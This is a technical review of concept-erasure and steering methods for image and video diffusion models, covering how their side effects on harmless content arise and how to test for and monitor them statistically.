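In *T2VUnlearning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) insert small trainable adapters after the attention layers and train them with ESD's loss. They found that a model trained to forget "beagle dog" could still generate one when the prompt added a grassy lawn, so they had a language model add such details to the training prompts. This created a risk that the video model would forget lawns too.

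One method adds two training terms to protect other content. The first uses attention maps to locate the target and penalises changes elsewhere in the clip. The second trains the model to keep drawing a related concept, such as "person" when erasing nudity. On HunyuanVideo, the share of frames with nudity fell from 78.1% to 12.7%, while VBench's score for drawing ordinary objects fell only from 88.6 to 87.0. Subject consistency on ordinary prompts fell from 95.5 to 94.7. Without the second term, the object score dropped to 68.4.

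These results look much better than Chen and Feng's, but the two tests used different prompts and base models. Ye and colleagues measured consistency on harmless prompts, whereas Chen and Feng used prompts for nudity, where the method had something to remove. Ye and colleagues describe protecting a related concept as a remedy for HunyuanVideo, so the CogVideoX version may lack this protection, which could partly explain why so many people disappeared.

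The paper's own results on the smaller CogVideoX model also show considerable damage. Erasing one of ten objects at a time reduced recognition of the other nine from 78.4% to 54.0%. On HunyuanVideo, raising the erasure strength η from 3 to 7 cut nudity from 12.7% to 1.2% of frames but lowered the object score from 87.0 to 73.5.

EraseAnything++, by Fan and colleagues, also trains add-on weights. It applies the full set of erasure and preservation losses to the first frame, because later frames build on it, and then applies similar losses to the whole clip. If a garbage truck drives into view only halfway through, removing it depends on the losses for the whole clip, because the truck isn't in the first frame.

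The training also limits how much each erasure step may harm preservation. If g_e and g_p are the directions that improve erasure and preservation, the method uses

step = g_e + λ g_p, where λ = max(0, (−g_p · g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖²)

Here ε is the harm to preservation that the method allows, and λ is a weight, not a steering strength. If g_p · g_e is −3, ‖g_p‖² is 4 and ε is 1, then λ is 0.5, and the harm falls from 3 to the permitted 1. In practice, the method estimates λ from changes in the preservation loss to save computation. The limit protects only what that loss measures, a sample of clips and concepts chosen for training.

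### Sparse features, and the methods side by side

CLEAR, the method proposed in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, intervenes before the video model starts. It places a sparse autoencoder in one layer of the text encoder and learns which layer best separates the target from related content. It then gives each feature a weight:

weight = 1 − (activation on related prompts without the target / largest such activation)

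CLEAR gives a low weight to features that are equally active for French horns and other brass instruments, so it mostly leaves them in place. On Wan 2.2, it reduced the share of frames showing French horns from 70.4% to 7.8%, while the strongest earlier method left 26.8%. Imaging and aesthetic quality scores remained comparable, but neither measures motion.

EraseSAE applies sparse features to the video itself. It reports higher SSIM than the methods it was compared with, which means its frames stay closer to the originals, but SSIM doesn't measure whether a movement continues naturally.

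The table separates results that developers report for their own methods from results that competing developers obtained in shared tests. The rows use different prompts and base models, so their numbers are not comparable.

| Method | Where it intervenes | Developers' own results | Results from others' shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | Prompt embeddings and predicted noise | Person still in 78.5% of frames; subject consistency 0.959 → 0.965 (CogVideoX, nudity) | – |
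| MUTE | Prediction at each step, before guidance | SSIM 0.31; 82.4% of quality votes against VideoEraser (Wan 2.1) | – |
| VideoEraser | Prompt embeddings and predicted noise | Other objects recognised: 71.8% → 60.1% (AnimateDiff) | Person still in 73.7% of frames; subject consistency 0.959 → 0.943 (CogVideoX, nudity) |
| T2VUnlearning | Adapters after the attention layers | Subject consistency 0.955 → 0.947 (HunyuanVideo, ordinary prompts) | Person still in 33.4% of frames; subject consistency 0.959 → 0.880 (CogVideoX, nudity) |
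| EraseAnything++ | Add-on weights, with extra losses on the first frame | Better temporal consistency than earlier methods (Open-Sora) | – |
| CLEAR | One layer of the text encoder | Comparable imaging and aesthetic quality (Wan 2.2, French horn) | – |
| EraseSAE | Sparse features of the video, by place and time | SSIM 8.3% higher than the strongest competitor's | – |

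## Can the intervention be confined to where it is needed?

Many side effects occur in content that needed no intervention, such as an unrelated prompt or the wall behind a person. Several recent methods therefore add a gate, a rule or small network that determines when or where the intervention acts. When the gate is fully closed, the model generates exactly what the base model would. But a gate can stay closed when the target is present, or open when it is absent. The CARE method of Upman and colleagues combines a gate with a corrected direction, which controls what the intervention removes.

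### Acting only on some prompts

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* proposes Interpret-then-Deactivate (ItD), which places a sparse autoencoder inside the text encoder. ItD lists the features that are most active for each target and drops any that are also active for a set of concepts to keep. It multiplies the remaining features by a negative number, rebuilds the prompt's embedding and calculates

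difference = ‖original embedding − rebuilt embedding‖²

The embedding should change a lot for a prompt about the target but little for one that barely uses the target's features. ItD compares the size of this change with a threshold to decide whether to pass on the original embedding or the rebuilt one.

In the test, the method erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A face detector no longer recognised any of them, and the pictures of 100 other celebrities were statistically indistinguishable from the base model's. On 10,000 prompts from real users, the FID between the edited model's pictures and the base model's was 0.91 (lower means less change), compared with 4.18 for the next best method and 11.10 for MACE.

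The autoencoder's training text included the names of the other celebrities, so the users' prompts were a fairer test. With the threshold set to catch every target prompt, the detector wrongly flagged just under 5% of the users' prompts.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when few prompts ask for the target. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts do, and the detector catches them all but also flags 4% of the others. It then edits 496 prompts, and 396 of them (80%) are harmless. Each harmless prompt gets the full edit, along with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. This damage barely changes FID because the other pictures are identical to the base model's.

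Nudity was harder to detect than celebrities. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.02 to 30.42, so the gate must have opened for some of them. The method also missed some nudity. A detector still found 18 exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts, down from 743, and attack prompts succeeded 12.6% of the time.

Even when a method detects the concept correctly, removing it can change the rest of the scene. In one example, removing an artist's style produced a photo of a person, although the original pictures contained no people.

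### Using features to detect but not to edit

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoder features are good for detecting concepts but poor for controlling them. They tested four autoencoder methods, including SAeUron, by using them to remove everyday objects. Three of the methods ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one on SDXL Turbo.

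At SAeUron's median multiplier, 27.6% of the edited activation values fell outside the model's original distribution, and on SDXL Turbo the figure was 83.7%. Cassano and colleagues blame such values for visible faults in the pictures. A vision-language model flagged 57% of SAeUron's pictures as containing grey blobs or ghostly shapes or being nearly blank, compared with 2% of the unedited model's.

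Their alternative uses the same features only to locate the patches that contain the object. It then replaces each patch's activation with that of a randomly chosen patch elsewhere in the same image.

| Autoencoder | Artefacts, editing features | Artefacts, replacing patches | Object removed, editing features | Object removed, replacing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
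| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

People saw an even larger difference. Eighteen annotators found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures and 10% of those with replaced patches.

Reconstruction error could explain some of SAeUron's artefacts in this test, because Cassano and colleagues describe the method as replacing the activation with the autoencoder's copy, whereas Cywiński and Deja add back the part the copy misses. But G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo method avoid that error by adding a vector to the original activation, and they still produced artefacts in 43% and 61% of pictures, which supports the case against editing through features.

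It is less certain that unusual activations cause the artefacts. When Cassano and colleagues filled the patches with random noise instead, the average score for removal and retention was 89.9%, compared with 91.0% when they used patches from the same picture. They give no artefact rate for noise, so the benefit of keeping activations within the usual range is unclear.

Replacing patches has its own problems:

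- **Weak removal on SDXL Turbo.** The artefact rate fell to 8%, but the object disappeared from only about 14% of pictures.
- **Little help for some subjects.** With SAeUron, the artefact rate fell only from 57% to 53% for dogs and stayed at 31% for humans. For nudity with SAEmnesia, it fell from 98% to 40%, which is still high.
- **Spillover between patches.** Replacing only the patches that SAeUron flagged removed the object in just 49% of cases. Widening the area by one patch raised this to 85%, but recognition of other objects fell from 96% to 81%, below the 86% for editing features. A wrongly flagged patch now damages its neighbours too.
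- **Weaker resistance to attacks.** Under attack, SAeUron's removal rate fell to 28% with replaced patches and 34% with edited features.

The artefact check also covers only whether a picture has rich content and a consistent style, so a clean picture could pass even if it had lost another object from the prompt.

### Adjusting the strength

A gate can also open partway. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) trains a simple classifier at each layer and uses its output, h, to mix the original and steered activations:

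h = sigmoid(θ · x + b)

x_new = (1 − h) × x + h × steered x

At h = 0.9, the activation receives 90% of the steering, and at h = 0.1 it receives 10%. A false alarm with a low h therefore causes only part of the side effect, but an uncertain detection of the target also leaves part of it in place.

The blurring experiment on DMD2 used six harmless concepts, including bananas, castles and elephants, as stand-ins for unsafe content. Each classifier was trained on 32 prompts with the concept and 32 without it. Plain steering affected every picture alike, while DSAS mainly blurred the pictures with the concept and preserved the others better.

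Within a picture, however, DSAS "typically fails to precisely localize the concept" and spreads the blur more widely. This is probably because the developers had no labels showing which patches contained a banana, so they trained each classifier on the average activation of the whole picture. The classifier learns to recognize pictures that contain bananas, but not to tell a banana from the napkin underneath it. If the same is true of nudity, steering could alter the mirror as well as the man in front of it.

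DSAS skipped layers where the classifier's accuracy was below 75%. Without this rule, a useless classifier would output about 0.5 for every picture, so each would get about half the steering. The comparison prompts were unrelated to the target, so it is unclear whether a gate for bananas would also open for lemons.

### Waiting until the layout has formed

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, hold the steering back during the early denoising steps. Their method adds

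change = s × f(t) × (γ ⊙ x + β)

where x is a normalised activation, s is the strength, and γ and β come from the prompt. The gate f(t) is close to zero in the early steps and rises towards the end.

Delaying the intervention until the gate opens should protect layout, because by then the latent already contains the arrangement of the main objects, and the remaining steps mostly refine texture and style.

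Wu and Summa tested the method by adding artistic styles. With Art Nouveau on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP similarity to the base model's pictures was 0.93 at s = 1 and 0.87 at s = 1.5. On SDXL, the scores at the same settings were 0.83 and 0.78. CLIP similarity is only a rough guide to layout. They also report that removing the gate disrupted content at high strengths.

Late steering may work for surface details such as blood on a shirt or a logo on a car. Other unsafe content, such as two bodies in a sexual pose or a gun pointed at someone's head, depends on composition, which is already set when steering starts. A gentle edit might then add clothes or blur the gun but leave the act recognisable, while a strong one might ruin the image. The warm-up period in Safe Latent Diffusion, which also delays steering, involves the same compromise.

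This limit is an inference, not an experimental result. Wu and Summa say that suppressing concepts is unexplored, and they don't claim that their findings extend to spatial layout.

### Acting only on part of the picture

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, choose both the time and the place from the picture as it forms. At each step, their method calculates

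alignment = cosine(prompted − unprompted, unsafe − unprompted)

Once the alignment passes a threshold, the correction stays on for all later steps. Attention maps then mark the regions that match each kind of unsafe content, using example words and pictures. In each region, the method adds

correction = s × M × (safe − unsafe)

where M is the mask and "safe" is the prediction for a suitable substitute, such as "clothed person" for "naked body".

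Keeping the correction on avoids sudden switching but makes false alarms more harmful. If a harmless prompt had a 1% chance of passing the threshold at each of 50 steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower. The mask would still limit the damage, as it does in MUTE.

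Masks are less useful when the target and the non-target content occupy the same place. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the features in the marked region to zero, which could remove a person along with their nudity. The IRECE method in *M-ErasureBench* (2025) replaces the region with noise at one chosen step, and the remaining steps redraw it. A safe substitute gives the model more guidance about what to put in the region. *GRACE* (2026) guides the model towards one and varies its intervention with the denoising step.

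### Combining the signals in video

In video, the region to edit moves from frame to frame. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, therefore calculate a gate for each position in the clip from the evolving video, the denoising step and the prompt:

gate = visual signal × step signal × prompt signal

The gate is the product of three signals, each between 0 and 1. If the visual and step signals are 0.9 but the prompt signal is 0.1, the gate is only about 0.08. Multiplying the signals reduces false alarms, but one wrongly low signal can cause a miss.

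The gate controls an edit within a subspace of only 4 or 12 dimensions of the activations, depending on the model. The edit moves the activation towards a substitute, such as a woman in a swimsuit in place of a naked woman. Training also penalises the gate for opening on harmless prompts, including some about clothed people.

On ordinary nudity prompts, the share of videos with nudity in at least one frame fell from 20.3% to 1.7% on the 2-billion-parameter CogVideoX and from 26.8% to 7.5% on HunyuanVideo. T2VUnlearning reduced the share to 7.5% on CogVideoX and 17.8% on HunyuanVideo.

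For harmless prompts, the average gate value stayed below 0.035, and most VBench scores on CogVideoX hardly changed. Every clip still had strong movement, and motion smoothness fell only from 0.872 to 0.868. But the score for performing the requested human action fell from 93.8% to 89.5%, and aesthetic quality fell from 0.575 to 0.540. Prompts about people are close to the concept of nudity, so the gate may open more for them than it does on average.

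To find out what the gate contributes, Liao and colleagues removed parts of the method on HunyuanVideo. The last four columns are VBench scores:

| Version | Videos with nudity | Objects drawn | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Background consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.8% | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Full CleanVideo | 7.5% | 96.2 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| No gate | 14.2% | 95.8 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
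| No penalty for opening on harmless prompts | 10.5% | 88.5 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 90.5 |
| No visual signal | 9.8% | 96.4 | 92.5 | 96.0 | 94.2 |
| No step signal | 8.4% | 94.5 | 88.6 | 93.5 | 96.8 |
| No prompt signal | 7.8% | 94.2 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 97.2 |

Removing the whole gate nearly doubled the nudity rate but lowered each quality score by less than one point. In this test, the gate did more to improve removal than to prevent side effects. Removing just one signal sometimes did much more damage than removing all three, which is hard to explain if each signal only makes the gate more selective. Liao and colleagues disabled a signal by fixing it at 0.5. If they did this after training, some of the damage could come from using the gate in a way it was not trained for.

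The most useful signal also depends on the target. Without the visual signal, chainsaws remained in 20.8% of frames instead of 6.8%. Removing Van Gogh's style, which covers the whole picture, depended most on the prompt signal. Without that signal, the style remained in 36.5% of frames instead of 25.5%.

CleanVideo still misses some content. When it erased objects from CogVideoX, the target appeared in only 1.4% of frames on average, but 10% of videos showed it in at least one frame. Under two attacks designed to recover nudity, 22% and 28% of videos were unsafe. In a test of only 12 prompts for static gore, 35% of videos still showed gore. Liao and colleagues left violent actions out of that test because CleanVideo needs an unsafe visual state that it can reliably pair with a clean substitute.

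## How can side effects be tested for and caught?

A gate that wrongly opens on 4% of harmless prompts barely changes FID, so developers need a test that finds individual damaged pictures. They can run the base and altered models on the same prompts and seeds, at several strengths, and count what each picture loses. Most parts of this test come from published benchmarks, but combining them is still a proposal.

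### Choosing the prompts

| Prompt set | Example when the target is nudity | What it can reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompts | "a naked man in front of a mirror" | Whether the nudity has gone and the man and mirror remain | Established for the nudity, less common for the rest |
| Neutralised prompts | "a man in front of a mirror" | Damage to the closest harmless content | Recent |
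| Close neighbours | "a swimmer on a beach" | Over-erasure | Established |
| Unrelated prompts | "a bowl of lemons" | General damage | Established |
| Number and position | "two benches to the left of a car" | Missing or misplaced objects | Established for ordinary models, recent for erasure |
| Required motion (video only) | "a man waves, then sits down" | Frozen or wrong movement | VBench scores single actions; a sequence is a proposal |

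Tests on prompts that include the target concept should score that concept separately from everything else in the prompt. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports separate scores for prompts with Van Gogh's style. After erasure, the score for the style fell by 79.3% and the score for the rest of the prompt fell by 12.4%.

Neighbours and unrelated prompts also need separate scores, and *TILDE* (2026) keeps them in separate sets. Wang and colleagues explain how to interpret the two scores together. If an altered model keeps 60% of the base model's accuracy on neighbours and 98% on unrelated prompts, the damage is concentrated around the target. If it keeps 60% on both, the whole model has deteriorated.

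Developers who choose by hand which related concepts to test can pick easy ones. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) present a tool that uses a language model to choose them. The tool prompts the language model three times for ten concepts near the target, merges the lists, has the model rank the merged list three times in shuffled order, and keeps the top ten. It then compares 30 images of each concept from the base diffusion model with 30 from the altered one.

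When "Formula 1 car" was erased, the concepts that a language model ranked closest to it tended to change most, and more capable language models predicted the damage better. But a language model's ranking may leave out concepts that only look like the target, such as bananas and lemons for Pikachu. Testers should therefore add concepts that share the target's colour or shape.

The test prompts should also differ from those the method used to protect the model. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* splits 80 everyday concepts in half, protects one half during training and tests on the other. Images of the held-out concepts lost hardly any quality, although the paper measured this with CLIP scores, which miss many faults.

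### Seeds and strengths

Paired generation is an established practice, which Saha and colleagues use in their tests. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) compares methods on one fixed seed and then across different seeds.

Tests need several seeds because the starting noise affects whether a fault appears. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) searches for starting noise that brings an erased concept back, and finds that tests with fixed noise can miss failed erasures. Tests can miss side effects for the same reason. If a dog disappears under 10% of seeds, the chance of missing the fault is 90% with one seed, 66% with four, and 35% with ten.

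Most methods also have a setting that trades erasure against retention. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025), it is a weight called β, and higher values favour retention. A developer who reports only one setting can choose it to make either the erasure score or the retention score look good.

Suppose method A removes the target from 95% of pictures and keeps 80% of other content, while method B removes it from 85% and keeps 90%. These figures don't show which method is more precise. If B keeps only 70% when its strength is high enough to remove the target from 95% of pictures, A does less damage for the same amount of erasure. Developers should therefore report removal and preservation across the full range of strengths, starting from the base model, though many papers report only a default setting. Anyone who picks a strength from these results should test it again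 on new prompts, because it may have looked best partly by chance.

### Telling damage from chance

Suppose a tester generates 400 pairs of pictures from harmless prompts and checks whether the requested subject appears:

| | Present after | Missing after |
|---|---|---|
| **Present before** | 334 | 34 |
| **Missing before** | 10 | 22 |

The subject appears in 368 pictures before the intervention and 344 after it, a fall from 92% to 86%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results, ignores the 356 pairs that did not change. If the intervention made no difference to how often the subject appears, losses and gains should be about equally common among the other 44. The statistic is

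(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) ≈ 13.1

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time, and values of 13.1 or more about three times in 10,000. Comparing 92% with 86% while ignoring the pairing would give a statistic of only 7.4, so the same pictures are stronger evidence when paired.

The pairs also show that the net fall of 24 consists of 34 losses and ten gains. More than 9% of the pictures that had the right subject lost it, and the gains don't help the users who asked for those 34 pictures.

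Some losses may not be specific to removing the concept, because any disturbance to the model can make a subject appear or disappear. To check this, a tester could also run the model with a random change of the same size, as in the tests of MUTE, which used a random direction. If the random change loses nearly as many subjects, most of the damage comes from disturbing the model rather than from removing that particular concept.

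McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 400 pairs come from 100 prompts with four seeds each, and all four seeds of a prompt always give the same result, the tester really has only 100 pairs. The statistic would then be 3.3, which is no longer convincing. Real results fall between full independence and full agreement among a prompt's seeds. A tester can use one seed per prompt, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts with all their seeds.

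If the judge gets 2% of pictures wrong at random, it will report about 16 changes among 400 pairs that didn't change. A person should therefore check the 44 pairs that differ, which takes much less time than checking all 800 pictures.

Saha and colleagues collected suitable data for this test, with paired seeds and yes/no answers, but they mainly report average accuracies. Reporting losses and gains separately is a proposal, but it requires no extra images.

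### Catching collapse

A model can collapse in two ways. Its images for different prompts may become similar, or it may generate nearly the same image for one prompt regardless of the seed.

*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes a way to detect the loss of variety across seeds, which it uses to identify who owns a model. The method generates several images from one prompt, measures their similarity with a network trained to spot copied images, and flags the prompt as collapsed if the similarity passes a threshold. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this measure clearly separates prompts that cause collapse from normal ones. The unaltered model already collapses on some prompts, so a tester should count only the prompts that collapse after the intervention but not before.

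Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, provide measures that cover both kinds of collapse. The simpler version uses Tᵢⱼ, the similarity between prompts i and j, and Xᵢⱼ, the similarity between their pictures:

variety within prompts = Σ Tᵢⱼ² / Σ (Tᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ)²

variety due to prompts = n² Σ (Tᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ)² / (Σ Xᵢⱼ² × Σ Tᵢⱼ²)

Here n is the number of pictures, and each sum covers every pair, including each picture with itself. Suppose a tester runs ten unrelated prompts with four seeds each, and that similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for different ones:

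| What the model draws | Variety within prompts | Variety due to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 different pictures | 4 | 10 |
| One picture per prompt, whatever the seed | 1 | 10 |
| The same four stock pictures for every prompt | 4 | 1 |
| One stock picture for everything | 1 | 1 |

Checking only across seeds would miss the model with four stock pictures. In practice, similarities fall between 0 and 1, so the scores mean little until they are compared with the base model's. Jalali and colleagues designed the measures to compare the diversity of generative models, so using them to test erasure is a proposal.

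Averages can still miss a stock scene that appears only occasionally. If 50 of 1,000 prompts produce the same brick wall, pairs of matching pictures make up only about 0.25% of all pairs. Testers should therefore also group near-identical pictures and look at the largest groups. Komaei Koma and colleagues found their brick walls and generic figures by looking at example pictures, and grouping would let testers count them. Each prompt needs a different seed, because shared starting noise can also make pictures look alike.

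### Checking videos

For video, the tester should check every frame for the target. Sampling frames, as Chen and Feng do, can miss a brief appearance. If a tester samples every eighth frame, the target can appear for seven frames in a row without being seen.

Checking every frame also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one frame in 1,000, it will flag about 12% of clean 128-frame clips at least once. A person can review the flagged clips, or the tester can count a detection only when two neighbouring frames are flagged. Recording when the target first appears would also reveal the late returns that Fan and colleagues warn about. The frame-by-frame check should also cover the people and objects that are meant to stay.

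Loss of motion needs a separate test. VBench's dynamic degree metric uses only the strongest 5% of the movement between frames, as *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025) explains. A video of a dancer can therefore pass because the camera moves, even if the dancer stands still.

*WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, stops frozen clips from earning high consistency scores:

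adjusted consistency = consistency × min(1, dynamic degree / γ)

With a consistency of 0.98, a dynamic degree of 0.1 and a threshold γ of 0.4, the adjusted score is only 0.245. The adjustment suits only prompts that require motion, because it would wrongly penalize a still clip if the prompt asked for a sleeping cat. The adjusted score also doesn't show whether the clip lost consistency or movement, so a tester should report both separately.

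No single motion score is reliable enough to use alone. *DynaCue* (2026) makes three comparisons between groups of videos that people had rated differently. Dynamic degree detected the difference in one, temporal consistency in another and motion smoothness in the third. One proposal for a more direct test is to ask a judge that watches the whole clip whether the man waves, and apply McNemar's test to the movements lost and gained.

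### What eval-unlearn standardises

The open-source library *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) makes some of this work available as ready-made software. It runs 12 erasure methods, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4 except Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses its own variant. Researchers at Imperial College London fixed the versions of these methods in September 2026, and the library records every setting so that others can repeat a test. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark has far more prompts, 16,000 per target, but Mansi and colleagues say it is harder to extend with new methods.

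The library has nine metrics:

- **Erasure:** the share of I2P prompts that still produce the target.
- **Resistance to attacks:** the success rates of three attacks, called Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D.
- **General quality:** FID, CLIP score and TIFA.
- **Erasure and retention together:** UA-IRA and ERR.

The UA-IRA metric averages the share of target prompts that no longer produce the target and the share of prompts for one related concept that still work. Users supply both sets of prompts, according to Eval-Learn's *UA-IRA*. The average is hard to interpret because a model that draws a brick wall for every prompt scores 0.5 (1 for erasure and 0 for retention), and so does an unaltered model (0 and 1). The ERR metric, which works only for nudity, avoids this problem by taking the harmonic mean of erasure, retention and resistance to attacks. According to Eval-Learn, this mean is zero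 if any of the three is zero.

The first public results are also for nudity. The table shows seven of the 12 methods from Eval-Learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*. SSD weakens the weights most important to the target, and TraSCE steers the model during generation.

| Rank | Method | I2P prompts that still work | MMA-Diffusion attacks that work | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
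| 1 | SSD | 0% | 8% | 158 | 25.5 | 0.13 |
| 2 | MACE | 4% | 8% | 133 | 26.4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | UCE | 6% | 8% | 130 | 27.2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | SAFREE | 16% | 33% | 134 | 26.3 | 0.40 |
| 9 | ESD | 0% | 0% | 242 | 21.4 | 0.13 |
| 11 | TraSCE | 0% | 0% | 231 | 16.7 | 0.00 |
| 12 | Concept Steerers | 0% | 0% | 237 | 15.6 | 0.07 |

ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers blocked every prompt and attack shown on the leaderboard, but had the three worst FID and CLIP scores of all 12 methods. Eval-Learn's *Concepts* calls this over-erasure.

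The exact numbers are much less reliable. All the I2P results are multiples of 2%, the Ring-A-Bell results are multiples of 10%, and the TIFA scores are consistent with multiples of 1/15. This suggests that each method was tested on about 50 pictures, ten attacks and 15 questions, although the library's default for TIFA is 200 prompts. If TIFA did use only 15 questions, the difference between scores of 0.13 and 0.20 is one answer.

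Small samples could also explain the high FIDs. Every method on the leaderboard scores above 125. According to Eval-Learn's *FID*, unmodified models usually score 10 to 30, and results from 50 or fewer pictures are not meaningful. Chance cannot explain the low TIFA scores, however. MACE scores 0.20 on the leaderboard but scored 62.6 out of 100 in Yousaf and colleagues' tests. The leaderboard has no row for the base model, so readers can't tell how much of these poor scores comes from the test itself.

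The settings may also differ. In Kim and Ghadiyaram's own tests, Concept Steerers lowered the CLIP score by only half a point, so the leaderboard result probably comes from a much higher strength or a different implementation. Plotting the score at several strengths would help to settle this.

The overall ranking combines safety and quality, but the leaderboard doesn't show everything that goes into it. Working backwards from the published scores gives safety scores of 0.93 for TraSCE and 0.75 for Concept Steerers, even though both blocked every attack shown. The difference may come from P4D and ERR, which are missing from the table.

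A standard run generates pictures only from the altered model, so users cannot count losses and gains from it. The library also has no neutralised prompts, collapse check or video test, and its general retention metric covers only one related concept at a time. Users can partly fill these gaps by running the base model through the same metrics, since the library accepts any compatible model, and by giving UA-IRA neutralised prompts as its retention set. Mansi and colleagues plan to add newer versions of Stable Diffusion, more concepts, and measures of speed and memory.

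### Monitoring a model in use

Once a model is in use, the operator usually has only the altered picture. Generating an unaltered version for every request would double the computation and, for unsafe prompts, produce the content the operator wants to prevent. The measures below are proposals, because the published tests were all run before release.

The simplest test is to keep a fixed set of harmless prompts and seeds with the base model's images for them. The operator can rerun the set after every update and count losses and gains as before. This catches damage from a new version of the model or filter, but only for the kinds of prompts in the set.

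A vision-language model can check a random sample of outputs from real requests for blank pictures and missing subjects. This check doesn't show whether the base model would have failed too, so the operator needs to know which requests the intervention changed. Suppose the intervention acts on 5% of requests and raises the share with a missing subject from 8% to 14% among them. The overall share rises only from 8% to 8.3%, which would be easy to miss. If the operator logs when the intervention acts, they can compare those requests with the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because prompts that trigger a nudity filter more often involve people and may be harder to draw even without the intervention.

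Some methods already record the information needed for such a log. SIRUS, for example, records what kind of match led it to edit a prompt. When it relies on similarity instead of an exact match, it intervenes more strongly when the similarity is lower. A harmless prompt that SIRUS flags by mistake could therefore get some of the strongest treatment, so these prompts deserve the most checks. Weight edits such as ESD produce no such log because they affect every request.

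Operators can also watch for collapse without a base model. Jalali and colleagues' measures compare pictures from similar prompts, so they don't need several pictures per prompt. An operator could calculate them each week and investigate any fall in variety. The scores can also change because users ask for different things, so the operator should first check whether the fixed prompts show the same fall.
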